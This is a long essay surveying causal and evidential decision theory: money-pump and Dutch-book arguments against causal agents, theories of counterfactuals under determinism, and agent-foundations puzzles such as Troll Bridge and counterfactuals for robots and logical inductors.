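*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which a causal agent hands over money that he could have kept, which he never does in Newcomb's problem. A seller offers him two boxes at $1 each, and he can buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

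A box costs $1, and whichever one the agent buys holds $3 with probability 0.25. Its expected value is therefore $0.75, so he loses $0.25 on average by buying it. An agent who conditions on his action expects this loss and doesn't buy.

A causal buyer reasons from what he believed before choosing. At least one box must contain money, because the seller can't have predicted that he would buy both. The probabilities he gives to each box containing money therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying the corresponding box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

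Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice that turns the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer forecasts his own behavior as he would forecast anything else. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20, even though he could lose nothing by refusing on both days.

A buyer who pays on Monday knows of a sequence of acts that would leave him $0.20 richer. This is awkward for anyone who defends two-boxing on the principle that you should avoid an act when you know of a better one. According to Schwarz, Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences.

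Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate that any predictive accuracy above one half is enough if the seller adjusts the money in the boxes. At 55 per cent, for example, any amount between $2 and about $2.22 works. Causal theorists might deny that a seller could predict them, but people are fairly predictable even when they try not to be. In about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human players, one online program reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost.

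An unpredictable coin would help the buyer, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing it, and the seller could empty the boxes if she saw him toss it. On Tuesday, he could also follow the policy he would have chosen on Monday. This would save him the $0.20, but it wouldn't protect him when he faces the boxes without an earlier choice.

Another response is to drop the assumption that the buyer cares only about the average result. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, shows that in similar cases with a safe option, CDT recommends the risky act only to risk-neutral agents, so a risk-averse causal agent can take the safe option. A cautious buyer would then keep his dollar. However, the seller could put nearly $4 in each box and still expect a profit, and that might tempt a buyer who is only mildly cautious.

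EDT also leads agents to pay to constrain their later choices, as with the light. Oesterheld and Conitzer think the causal buyer's conflict is worse. An evidential agent changes her mind because she sees something, whereas nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday except that the time comes for the buyer's own choice.

### Demski's Dutch book

Abram Demski wanted an argument that would cover any decision in which intervening and conditioning give different expectations. His first attempt, in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), uses Death in Damascus. In this problem, an agent can stay in the city or run, but Death has predicted where it will be and is waiting there. A causal agent that is equally likely to do either assigns an even chance of escape to each act, although conditioning on either act gives it no chance of escape.

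The bookie makes two offers:

1. While the agent is choosing, it can pay 1 unit for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. By intervening, this is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent accepts.
2. Just after it has acted, and before it observes anything, it can receive 0.5 in return for giving up 3 if it survives. The agent now takes its act as evidence of where Death is and expects to die, so it accepts.

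The payments of 3 cancel, and the agent has lost 0.5 whether it lives or dies. Even if the agent foresees this, it calculates that refusing the bet would not help. The bookie will make the second offer anyway, so the agent expects to owe 3 if it survives, and the bet would cover that debt.

Demski published a stronger version in 2020, in which the agent buys before the decision and sells during it. Let U be the utility the agent gets from the original problem, and let cdt(a) and edt(a) be the expected utility of an act a by intervening and by conditioning. Suppose cdt(a) is higher than edt(a).

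1. Just before the decision, the bookie sells the agent a contract for 2d. If the agent does a, the contract pays cdt(a) − U, and if this is negative, the agent pays the bookie. If the agent does anything else, the contract is void.
2. As part of the decision itself, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for d.

Before the decision, the agent bets on its own act as it would on any other event. It values the contract at P(a) × (cdt(a) − edt(a)), which is positive, so it buys if the price is low enough. While deciding, it evaluates each act by intervening. If it considers a, it expects the contract to pay cdt(a) − cdt(a) = 0, and if it considers any other act, the contract is void. Since the contract seems worthless either way, the agent sells it for d, and has a net loss of d whichever act it takes. If edt(a) is higher than cdt(a), the bookie reverses the sign of the payment.

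In Murder Lesion, the contract pays the assassin 4 − U if she shoots, so she collects 14 if she misses and owes 6 if she hits. Beforehand, the contract is worth 0.28 × (4 + 5) = 2.52 to her, so she buys it for 2. While she is deciding, it is worth 0.3 × 14 − 0.7 × 6 = 0, so she sells it for 1.

Joyce's more careful assassin seems to be vulnerable too. If she is 60 per cent likely to shoot when her deliberation settles, the value of shooting is 0 when calculated by intervening and −5 when calculated by conditioning. A contract that pays −U if she shoots is then worth 3 to her beforehand and 0 while she decides. She might refuse to bet while deciding, because Joyce says that her probabilities then measure the strength of her motives and are no longer plain predictions.

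One could object that the agent is entitled to change its mind, since it knows more once it is considering a particular act. Demski answers that the agent observes nothing between the two offers. Even if it did learn something, it should not buy a contract that it will sell at a loss whatever it learns. The bookie does not cheat either, because he uses only probabilities and expectations that the agent also has.

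The argument works only if the action a has a probability above zero. If the agent is certain it will not do a, the contract is worthless from the start. A two-boxer who is certain of her choice can therefore keep believing that one-boxing would have made her $1,000 poorer. Demski thinks realistic agents are rarely that certain.

He thinks an agent's expectations about what would happen if it took an action should match its expectations conditional on taking that action. He does not conclude that agents should follow EDT, because he thinks Troll Bridge shows the danger of computing the first kind of expectation by conditioning.

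### The cosmic-ray objection

In the comments on *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Diffractor tests the 2019 argument on a version of the cosmic-ray problem. An agent can take a left path, worth 0, or a right path, worth −10. Being struck by a cosmic ray lowers the agent's payoff by 1,000. The agent slightly prefers the left, so when it goes right, a ray has almost always struck it. Going right is worth about −10 if the agent intervenes on the action, and about −1,010 if it conditions on it.

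The bookie can exploit this gap with the 2019 bets only by getting the agent to go right. Diffractor supposes that the bookie offers a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right and no ray has struck. Going right is then worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which is better than going left. But the bet gives the agent an ordinary reason to go right, so going right is no longer a sign of a ray, and the agent has no reason to sell the bet back at a loss.

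The objection is to the premise that a bookie can add bets to a decision without changing what the agent does and, as a result, what the act indicates. Diffractor concludes that the argument works in Death in Damascus but not in general.

Demski answers by making the bets too small to affect the choice. He supposes that a ray strikes once in a million decisions and that the agent explores once in a billion. Before the decision, the agent can pay one millionth of a unit for a bet that returns 2 units if it goes right and a ray has struck. The bet is worth about two millionths, so the agent buys it. During the decision, it can receive a tenth of a millionth for giving up 2 units in the same circumstances. If it accepts both offers, the payments of 2 units cancel and it loses 0.9 millionths of a unit.

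This version also has a gap. An agent considering the left path would accept the second offer, because the bet can't pay there. But if it considers going right, intervening leaves the chance of a ray at one in a million. Giving up the 2 then loses two millionths in expectation, so the agent should refuse.

The 2020 contract closes the gap. Calculated by intervening, going right is worth exactly −10.001, so the contract pays 999.999 if a ray has struck and costs the agent 0.001 if not. The expected payment is zero whichever path the agent considers, so the agent sells in either case. The contract also gives the agent no incentive to go right, which answers Diffractor's objection.

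A difficulty remains, because the contract works like insurance against a ray strike. If the agent chooses the left path, arrives safely and sells the contract for whatever price it can get, it has done nothing foolish, since it would have collected nearly 1,000 if a ray had struck. It suffers a *certain* loss only if it also sells the contract when a ray sends it to the right. A commenter on the 2020 version raised a similar point about agents that take their less favored acts only when exploring.

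Demski replies that even if such an agent escapes the Dutch book, CDT still advises it to sell the contract whichever way it goes. CDT gives this advice even when the agent goes right, which is almost conclusive evidence that the contract will pay. This looks like bad advice because it ignores that evidence.

However, the bookie can take at most about 0.001, which is what the contract is worth to the agent before the decision, while the choice of path is worth 10. This maximum loss shrinks in proportion to the probability of the act, and Demski accepts that a gap between the two expectations becomes easier to defend as the act becomes rarer.

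## What to hold fixed when supposing a different act

A causal agent does not treat her act as evidence about its causes, but she still has to work out what would happen if she took it. To do this, she imagines a situation in which she takes the act, and that situation must differ from the actual one in some way that allows the act to happen. Rejecting conditioning does not determine what that difference should be.

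Wolfgang Schwarz defends CDT, but in *Why would you do that?* he worries about how to specify this part of the theory. In his main example, a woman who is afraid of heights sensibly stays away from the edge of a cliff, and he asks what would have happened if she had gone to the edge.

### What she would have been thinking

The question leads to a dilemma:

1. CDT values going to the edge by what would happen if she went.
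2. She has every reason to stay away, and she does stay away.
3. If she had gone, her beliefs and desires would have been either the same as they are or different.
4. Suppose they had been the same. She would have gone against all her own reasons, presumably because of a glitch in her brain. She would quickly have turned back, puzzled and disturbed, and looked for medical advice.
5. Suppose they had been different, so that going made sense to her. She would presumably not have been afraid of heights, and she might have enjoyed herself.
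6. She wants to know what it would be like to go to the edge with the fear that she has, and neither story tells her.

To see how this distorts the value of going, suppose the view is worth 3 units, her fear at the edge would subtract 10, and a fright followed by a visit to a doctor would subtract 5. Staying away is worth 0.

| What would have happened | Value of going |
|---|---|
| She stands at the edge, afraid (what she wants to know about) | −7 |
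| A glitch sends her towards the edge, and she turns back and sees a doctor | −5 |
| Her fear is gone, and she enjoys the view | 3 |

If her motives may change, CDT recommends going, as though she could choose to stop being afraid. If her motives stay the same, CDT recommends the right act for the wrong reason, as conditioning did for the hiker with the possible lesion. But if staying away were worth −6, the glitch would make going look better (−5 against −6), although it is actually worse (−7 against −6). Schwarz also considers giving each story some probability, but thinks this only combines their problems. With an even chance of each, going would be worth −1.

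The result of cutting the arrow into her act depends on how much of the walk counts as the act. If the act is her first few steps, the arrow from her motives to her next few steps remains, so she still turns back. If the act is the whole walk, she reaches the edge, but only because whoever drew the graph defined the act to extend that far. Soares and Fallenstein had the same difficulty deciding where a machine's circuits stop and its action starts.

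Schwarz's other example is Professor Procrastinate, who declines to write a review because he knows he would never finish it. Suppose his motives can change so that accepting would have made sense to him. If he had accepted, he would have believed that he would finish, perhaps because he had a stronger sense of duty. He probably would have finished, so CDT would wrongly tell him to accept. Letting motives change also guarantees that an agent would have maximized expected utility whatever she had chosen, but Schwarz thinks people can sometimes make choices that don't maximize it.

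A commenter on *Why would you do that?* replies with a puzzle from the philosopher Ned Hall. Bob pays little attention to clothes, so it seems true that if I had worn a pink shirt today, he would not have noticed. But if a tiny miracle turned my shirt pink in front of him, he would notice. We get the right answer by supposing that the shirt was pink all day. The commenter concludes that when we suppose something like this, we take other things for granted, for example that shirts do not change color by themselves.

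At the cliff, the commenter would presuppose that the woman's beliefs and desires do not suddenly change, and that whatever reason she had for going continues to motivate her until she gets there. She then arrives at the edge still afraid, which gives the value of −7. Schwarz asks what happens if she had no reason for going. If she notices that she is making a bizarre mistake, it should trouble her, and if she doesn't notice, she seems to have lost the ability to reflect on her choices. He adds that the shirt example works by changing what happened that morning, which an agent deciding now cannot do. The commenter agrees that decision theory needs but lacks its own account of which presuppositions to make. Without one, we can choose the presuppositions only if we already know the right answer.

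### A broken law or a different past

The laws of nature are deterministic if they and the initial conditions of the universe together fix everything that happens. Under such laws, the past guarantees that the woman stays away from the edge. If she had gone to it, either a law would have failed or the past would have been different all the way back to the beginning.

Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, presents the puzzle as four plausible claims that cannot all be true:

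1. If she had chosen differently, no law of nature would have failed.
2. If she had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same.
3. If she had chosen differently, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would both have been the case, then whatever they jointly guarantee would have been the case too.

The actual laws and initial conditions together guarantee every actual truth. So by claims 1, 2 and 4, every actual truth would still have been true, which contradicts claim 3.

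David Lewis gave up claim 1 and held that a small "miracle", or local failure of the laws, would have occurred shortly before she acted. Cian Dorr gives up claim 2 and holds that the initial conditions would have been different, though perhaps only slightly. Giving up claim 3 would mean that nothing ever depends on what anyone chooses.

Both views cause trouble for CDT in bets that Gallow adapts from Arif Ahmed. An agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and never fail, and she must take one of two bets:

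| | No law ever fails | Some law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

On Lewis's view, CDT recommends that an agent take bet B, although bet A seems the obvious choice. If she takes A, she gets $10, but if she had taken B, a law would have failed and she would have got $11. If she takes B, she gets $1, but if she had taken A, a law would have failed and she would have got nothing. So B is $1 better in either case. Dorr's view leads to the same bad advice when the bets are about the initial conditions instead of the laws. An agent who conditions on her act stays certain that the laws hold whichever bet she considers, so she values A at $10 and B at $1, and chooses A.

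### Gallow's separate models

Gallow wants CDT to recommend bet A in both cases, so he gives up claim 4. He evaluates counterfactuals with causal models, which use equations to describe how some variables determine others. One model has variables for her bet, whether a law fails, and her winnings. Her bet does not influence whether a law fails, so we hold the laws fixed when we change the bet, and bet B would have won $1. Another model has a variable for the initial conditions instead of the laws and gives the same result.

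On Lewis's view, a law fails if the bettor takes B and none fails if she takes A, so her bet may seem to influence the laws. Gallow answers that the bettor could have taken A in many slightly different ways. In a deterministic world each of those would also have needed a miracle, so miracles are not specific to B.

Gallow requires that the variables in a model can take any combination of values. The actual laws and initial conditions rule out bet B, so no single model may contain her bet, the laws and the initial conditions together. The requirement is separately motivated by cases like poker. Playing poker guarantees playing cards, so a model with a variable for each would wrongly treat the poker as a cause of the card playing. The theory implies that if she had taken bet B, the laws would have held, and also that the initial conditions would have been the same, but it leaves open whether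 *both* would have been true together.

Schwarz lists eleven worries about this in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. One concerns an agent who is confident about both the laws and the initial conditions. On Gallow's theory she should accept a deal that pays $1 if no law fails and costs her $1 otherwise. She should also accept a deal on the same terms about the initial conditions. But if someone offers her a single deal with the combined payoffs, the theory cannot say whether to accept. (Schwarz gives the single deal payoffs of $2, $1 and $0. For the two deals he describes, the totals should be $2, $0 and −$2, but the objection is the same.)

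Gallow calls this a nice argument and says he is undecided. He compares it with paying 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if a coin does not land heads, where you take the bet by flipping the coin. That bet is acceptable, and so is the same bet on the coin not landing tails, but a bet that it will land neither way is sure to lose. The comparison does not address Schwarz's point, because the losing bet does not pay the sum of the other two, which together would pay exactly $1 however the coin landed. Schwarz's single deal does pay the sum, so an agent who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently from the two separate deals.

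Schwarz also asks why two correct models of parts of the world should not combine into a larger one. Gallow replies that this would need new kinds of models, and that developing them would be worthwhile. But Schwarz points out that if we used such a model to set the agent's bet to B, the result would have to be a failed law, a different past or a logical impossibility, all of which Gallow's theory was supposed to avoid.

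### Kment's mixed rule

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks an agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision does not causally affect. These facts include the past, the laws and some later events. Suppose someone declines to buy lottery ticket 17, and 17 then wins a draw that depends on pure chance. If she had bought the ticket, 17 would still have won. But if the lottery company had used a different machine of the same kind, 17 might have lost, because the choice of machine helped cause the result.

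If determinism is true, she cannot hold all the unaffected facts fixed while supposing a different act. Kment therefore has her evaluate each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts leave it possible. He illustrates this with another of Ahmed's bets, in which the agent is certain of determinism and either raises her arm or keeps it down:

| | Past and laws guarantee that she keeps it down | They do not |
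|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keeps it down | $1 | −$10 |

If she raises her arm, the past and the laws cannot have guaranteed that she would keep it down, so she is certain to lose $1. She is certain to gain $1 if she keeps it down. But on Lewis's view of counterfactuals, CDT uses the same probability p of the left-hand column for both acts. Raising her arm is then worth 11p − 1 and keeping it down 11p − 10, so she should raise it according to CDT. On Kment's rule she should keep it down, because raising it is compatible with the unaffected facts only in the right-hand column.

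Kment shows that the rule is a mixture of EDT and CDT. Let D be the claim that the unaffected facts settle whether she does act a. Then

value of a = P(D | a is possible) × (EDT's value of a, given D) + P(not D | a is possible) × (CDT's value of a, given not D)

An agent should follow EDT if she is certain that the facts her choice doesn't affect settle what she will choose, and CDT if she is certain that they don't. In Newcomb's problem, she should therefore take one box if she is certain of determinism, and both boxes if she is certain that nothing settles her choice in advance.

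An agent who is unsure will nearly always take one box. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and that, if something does settle her choice, it is equally likely to settle it either way. EDT favors one-boxing by $979,000, while CDT favors two-boxing by only $1,000. The formula therefore favors one-boxing unless the weight on EDT is below 1 in 980, which means a probability of D below about 1 in 490. A causal theorist who gave determinism even a 1 per cent chance would have to take one box.

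The rule also brings back the brain-lesion problem. For a hiker at the fork who is certain of determinism, the rule is the same as EDT, so she values the better path at −81 when few healthy hikers use it. Eve would again take $1 instead of $100 if she expected to. A computer program that knows that its code and inputs fix its output is in the same position. Kment's rule handles bets on the past well, but deterministic agents who follow it need whatever answer evidentialists can give to the lesion and cosmic-ray problems.

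### Keeping the laws and changing the background

Computer scientists have made both ways of resolving the determinism puzzle precise. Pearl's interventions keep the background conditions and replace one of the laws. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, define the alternative, which keeps all the laws and traces the change back to different background conditions. Their example has three variables, each with a background term U for influences that the model leaves out:

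X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = X + Y + U₃

Suppose we observe that X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. The background terms must then be 1, 1 and −1. What would X and Z have been if Y had been 3?

| Method | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening on Y | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking, only U₂ changes | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking, only U₁ changes | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking, U₁ and U₂ change equally | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Intervening on Y does not change X, because Y does not cause X. Backtracking allows infinitely many answers, so choosing among them requires a measure of how close one set of background conditions is to another. In this example, the most probable value of X is 1 + r/(1 + r), where r increases with how readily U₁ changes relative to U₂.

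Backtracking also differs from simply conditioning on Y = 3. Someone who knew the equations and observed only that Y = 3 would expect X to be 1.5 and Z to be 4.5, if the background terms average zero. Backtracking starts from what actually happened, so it keeps U₃ at −1 instead of averaging over it.

If we use backtracking to suppose that the woman at the cliff walks to the edge, we must also suppose some change in the causes of her walk. She might have had no fear of heights, or been mistaken about where the edge was, or had a brain lesion. Which of these we suppose depends on the closeness measure, and the laws of nature do not supply that measure. So backtracking makes the choice in Schwarz's dilemma precise but does not settle it.

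A more serious limitation of backtracking as a guide to action is that models with different causal directions can give the same backtracking counterfactuals. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever two models have the same background variables and give the same results for every setting of them. Suppose a barometer needle always matches the pressure exactly. A model in which the pressure moves the needle and a model in which the needle changes the pressure can then give all the same backtracking counterfactuals. An agent deciding whether to hold the needle down needs to know which model is right, because holding it down would change the pressure only in the second.

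The paper recommends backtracking to diagnose what must have been different, and interventions to answer questions about effects. People seem to make a similar division. In experiments the paper cites, participants backtracked more when experimenters had explicitly asked them to think about the causes of the supposed event, but most did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects.

Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, define Lewis's small miracles exactly. They describe a situation by the facts that hold in it and a list of causal rules. One situation is at least as close to the actual one as another if it keeps every actual rule and every actual fact that the other keeps. A small miracle is a minimal change to the list of rules.

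In their example, a video game has a rule that pressing key 3 makes a character jump. Nobody is pressing a key, and the character is standing still. If the player pressed key 3, either the rule would hold and the character would jump, or the rule would fail and the character would stay still. The first situation keeps more of the rules and the second keeps more of the facts, so neither is closer to the actual one. It follows only that the character *might* jump if the player pressed key 3. It *would* jump if the player pressed key 3 and the rule still held.

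The paper is about causation, not choice. It proves that in models without causal loops, a standard definition of what actually caused an event does not need interventions. But a player deciding whether to press the key needs the answer "would", and she gets it only if she also supposes that the rule stays in place. The definition of closeness does not require her to suppose this.

### A robot that has read its own code

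For an artificial agent to act differently, a computation may have to give a different result. In Jessica Taylor's example, a robot learns that its source code is A, then takes act X although it believes that it could have taken Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X. If it could have taken Y, there must be a possible situation in which A outputs Y. But the output of a fixed program on fixed inputs is mathematically determined, so that situation is contradictory, and enough reasoning about it will reach the contradiction.

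Taylor considers two ways to avoid such impossible situations. She calls one counterfactual nonrealism. On this view there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. While the robot is still uncertain about its act, it can use ordinary logical "if" sentences to compare X with Y. Once it knows that it takes X, every such sentence about Y is trivially true. An observer with a faster computer may already know this while the robot is deciding, and so finds it hard to judge whether the robot is choosing well. Taylor also grants that a nonrealist agent will probably need something like the chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge is then a problem for it. (Abram Demski's theory of subjective counterfactuals is an attempt to avoid both spurious proofs and Troll Bridge.)

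Taylor came to prefer her other proposal, policy-dependent source code. A policy is a rule that gives an act for every series of observations. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been different, perhaps B. It would then have read B instead of A, because its programmers would have written B. This backtracking continues past the programmers until it ends in something like different initial conditions, different laws or a different random event.

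The supposed situation is now consistent, and the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem are harmless. Those proofs rely on program A outputting X, but a robot that took Y would not be running A. Taylor therefore thinks the chicken rule becomes unnecessary.

A commenter objects that the situations in which the robot runs other code may be very different from the real one. Suppose the robot has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid $10 while going right pays $5. To evaluate going right, the robot has to imagine a program that goes right despite this experience. Perhaps such programs exist mainly in worlds where going right pays $100. The robot would then go right, even though doing so pays only $5 in its own world.

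The commenter adds a rough estimate based on a series of unusual programs. Once at least N turns have passed, the Nth program goes right whenever it has done so on at most 1/N of its turns. If about one in ten of these programs is in a world with very high rewards, one should appear by about N = 10. Whenever the robot's share of right turns fell to a tenth, going right would be a sign that it was that program, so it would go right again. It could therefore never learn to go left much more than 90 per cent of the time. The hikers who took a worse path because it was a sign of a strong heart settled at about the same rate, for the same reason.

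Taylor replies that it would be even stranger for a program that maximizes some quantity to turn right when left is plainly better than for the program never to have been a pure maximizer. She thinks that if the robot goes right, it should conclude that it is not the maximizer it took itself to be. That is a sensible inference from an observed act, but so was the hiker's inference to a lesion. Taylor compares the problem to the smoking lesion and expects her proposal to have much in common with EDT. She does not claim to have worked it out in detail, but its advantage over impossible situations is that nothing in logic prevents somebody from working it out.

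### Treating actions as inputs

Another approach leaves the agent's code out of the supposition altogether. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are programs that accept any series of actions as input and produce observations and rewards as output. To evaluate an action it has never taken, AIXI gives that action to every program and averages the results:

value of a = Σₕ w(h) × (reward that program h predicts for input a)

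The weight w(h) depends on how simple the program is and how well it has predicted past observations, not on the action under consideration. The formula therefore has the same form as CDT's, with w(h) in place of P(s), and it never divides by the probability of the action. If Eve evaluated her options this way, considering the $100 would not raise the probability of a cosmic ray.

Diffractor notes that in a simple world AIXI can predict the results of actions it has never tried, much as people do. Unlucky initial weights can still keep it from ever trying a good action, but Diffractor finds this more acceptable than the dangers of random exploration.

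The method treats each action as an input from outside the world, so no hypothesis includes the process that chose it. A hypothesis can represent a predictor that reads the agent's code only as a program whose output happens to match the input. Another proposal is to give actions as inputs to the traders in a logical inductor. This would define predictions where conditioning gives 0/0, but a commenter on Diffractor's argument warns that there is no obvious guarantee that they would be good.

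### When a short law covers the untried act

Diffractor suggests a test for when an agent may trust a prediction about an act that nobody has tried. The test compares a table that lists how the world responds to each starting condition with a program that computes all the table's entries. If the program is much shorter than the table, Diffractor is willing to call the program's predictions legitimate counterfactuals.

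Suppose ten switches control a lamp, giving 1,024 possible settings. If the lamp's response to each setting is arbitrary, trying 1,000 of them reveals nothing about the other 24, as with the gambler's levers. But if the lamp is on exactly when an odd number of switches are up, that one rule covers every setting. Someone who has found it can predict the lamp's response to the untried settings with some confidence, even if one of them would be dangerous to test.

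The test explains why the hiker can be sure what the fall would do to her without consulting statistics. The laws of motion are short to state and have held up in a great many conditions.

But a short rule can also get the causation wrong. "A storm follows a low needle" is as short as "a storm follows low pressure", and the two fit equally well as long as nobody touches the barometer. So the agent has to check that its rule still holds when something other than the usual cause makes its condition true, as when the child holds the needle down.

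Even a correct law predicts nothing without a starting condition. If the woman at the cliff takes her position at the edge as the starting condition, she can use the laws of motion to predict what would happen if she slipped. If she takes the state of her brain a minute earlier, she has to decide whether to suppose that the fear is still there, and she can use the laws to work out the consequences of either choice.

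Diffractor suspects that mathematics, where an agent has to ask which computations its act controls, lies somewhere between physics and a row of unrelated levers. At Troll Bridge, for example, the agent cannot vary whether PA is consistent the way it can vary the switches on a lamp, so it has no record of other cases from which to find a short law about what crossing would do.

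## Counterfactuals that agree with conditional beliefs without being computed from them

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for a way for an agent to satisfy his Dutch-book argument and still cross the bridge. He proposes that the agent should have separate counterfactual and conditional expectations. The two should agree about the situations the agent is really in, but they may differ inside a hypothetical, such as one in which PA has proved that crossing is bad.

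### Adding an act to what one knows

Demski uses the name "inferential theory" for the idea that an agent should suppose an act by adding the act to what it knows, as evidential and proof-based agents both do. He considers this the core intuition behind EDT but thinks it is probably wrong.

The trouble comes from one valid inference. "If I cross, the bridge blows up" and "I cross" together imply "the bridge blows up". So once an inferential agent has proved the conditional, it values crossing at −10, however many times it has crossed safely. The Troll Bridge proof depends on this valuation, because it leaves the agent with no good reason to cross.

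To avoid the Troll Bridge problem, an agent must be able to place a high value on crossing even when it has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.

### Treating counterfactuals like probabilities

Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT, in a broad sense that covers any agent that chooses by counterfactuals. Demski was skeptical for a long time, because nobody could say what the correct counterfactuals about logic were. He gradually realized that Eisenstat didn't think there had to be correct ones.

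On this "subjective theory", counterfactual beliefs are like probabilities. Two people can rationally give rain different probabilities, but probability theory rules out one person giving 0.7 to both rain and no rain. Similarly, the subjective theory allows a wide range of counterfactual beliefs, and its aim is to find the few constraints that all of them must satisfy.

Demski writes C(A | B) for "if B were true, A would be true", and he proposes this constraint:

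if C(A | B) is true and B is true, then A is true

Suppose an agent believes that crossing would bring 10. Crossing and getting −10 would show that the belief was false, but if the agent stays off the bridge, nothing it sees can contradict the belief. The first obstacle listed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* is that untaken actions are not observable.

The permissive form of the theory adds few other constraints, and they don't rule out two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A permissive agent always takes the act with the highest counterfactual value. It has no chicken rule, because C(A | B) is still defined when the agent is certain that B is false. It doesn't explore at random either, though it may try an act that looks slightly worse if it expects to learn something useful.

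Demski rejects the permissive form because a two-boxer's counterfactual and conditional expectations can differ, and a bookie can exploit the difference. Eisenstat favored something like the permissive form for a while but later accepted the Dutch-book argument.

Demski proposes a restrictive form, whose constraints should be strong enough that the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations approach each other, given experience and good feedback. But the constraints must not force the two to be equal at every moment. In particular, a proof that B implies A must not be enough to establish C(A | B), or the agent could again make the inference that caused the trouble at the bridge.

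| | How the agent values an act | Does a proof that the act is bad settle its value? | Can the agent keep two-boxing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential | Adds the act to what it knows | Yes | No, if it is unsure what it will do |
| Permissive | Uses counterfactual beliefs with weak constraints | No | Yes |
| Restrictive | Uses counterfactual beliefs that experience brings into line with conditional ones | No | Not in the long run, if the theory works |

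### How the Troll Bridge proof fails

Demski offers a proof of concept. Imagine an agent whose counterfactual values simply happen to be +10 for crossing and 0 for staying off, and whose conditional expectations are the same. A bookie has no difference to exploit. The agent has no chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge only if an agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as following that rule. The argument then goes differently:

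1. Suppose that PA proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10. Its counterfactual value stays at +10, because no constraint ties that value to the proof.
3. The agent chooses by its counterfactual values, so it crosses.
4. It crossed because crossing looked best, which is a good reason. The troll does nothing, and the agent gets +10.

Löb's theorem would apply only if PA could prove that the bad result is true if it is provable. Here the agent gets +10 even if we suppose that such a proof exists, so the argument fails. Without the proof, the agent's conditional expectation can also stay at +10. The two values differ only at step 2, under the false supposition that the proof exists.

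The argument also fails if the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. This agent crosses whatever PA proves, so its crossing is not evidence of an inconsistency. Since PA can prove that the agent crosses, a proof that crossing leads to −10 would give a proof in PA that PA is inconsistent. But a consistent theory can wrongly prove that it is inconsistent, so PA cannot prove from this that the bridge would explode. An agent that gave inconsistency a 1 per cent chance could set both of its values at 9.8 and cross, like the ordinary gambler. One commenter on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* thinks a good theory should work this way, with the decision to cross depending only on how much the agent trusts PA.

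### Could an agent learn the right values?

The proof of concept assumes the right counterfactual values from the start, but a real agent would have to learn them. Demski explores this with a small version of Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1, and the other holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take it alone. The agent's counterfactual values are prices in a logical inductor's market, where traders bet on them.

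Some traders accept the "physical" hypothesis that the agent's choice makes no difference to what is in the box. Others accept the "logical" hypothesis that one-boxing would pay $10 and two-boxing $1. The physical hypothesis gives values that depend on p, the probability that the agent will one-box:

| | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, p = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Physical, p = 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
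| Physical, p = 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Logical, any p | 10 | 1 |

Both hypotheses predict that two-boxing yields 1 when the agent is certain to two-box, and that one-boxing yields 10 when it is certain to one-box. Their predictions differ only for the act that the agent won't take, so the outcome can't be evidence for one hypothesis over the other. When p is 0.5, it seems that the outcome could be, because the logical hypothesis makes the better prediction about whichever act the agent takes.

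Demski suspects that the logical traders still can't profit. Suppose the physical traders dominate the market, so the prices are 5 and 6. A logical trader buys one share in the payoff from one-boxing and sells one share in the payoff from two-boxing.

| What the agent does | One-boxing share | Two-boxing share | Trader's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Rises from 5 to 10, gains 5 | Rises from 6 to 11, loses 5 | 0 |
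| Takes both boxes | Falls from 5 to 0, loses 5 | Falls from 6 to 1, gains 5 | 0 |

The trader is right about the act the agent takes, but the dominant traders set the price for the other act, and no observation contradicts that price. A permissive agent might therefore keep two-boxing forever. A commenter suggested that the price for the untaken act might stay where it was, in which case the logical trader would gain. Demski said it would be great if this was right, since he had tried and failed to show that the physical traders lose.

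Eisenstat once argued that the two-boxer's beliefs are reasonable for an agent who suspects that the predictor rewards experiments. If the predictor fills the box only when the agent one-boxes out of curiosity, the agent can never learn by experiment what one-boxing for the money would bring. Demski replies that this doesn't justify a way of learning that favors the physical hypothesis forever in the ordinary version of the problem.

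#### Bets that the market cancels

The table suggests a remedy in which the market cancels all bets about the act the agent does not take. The logical trader would then gain 5 whatever the agent did, so logical traders would grow rich and the agent would learn to one-box.

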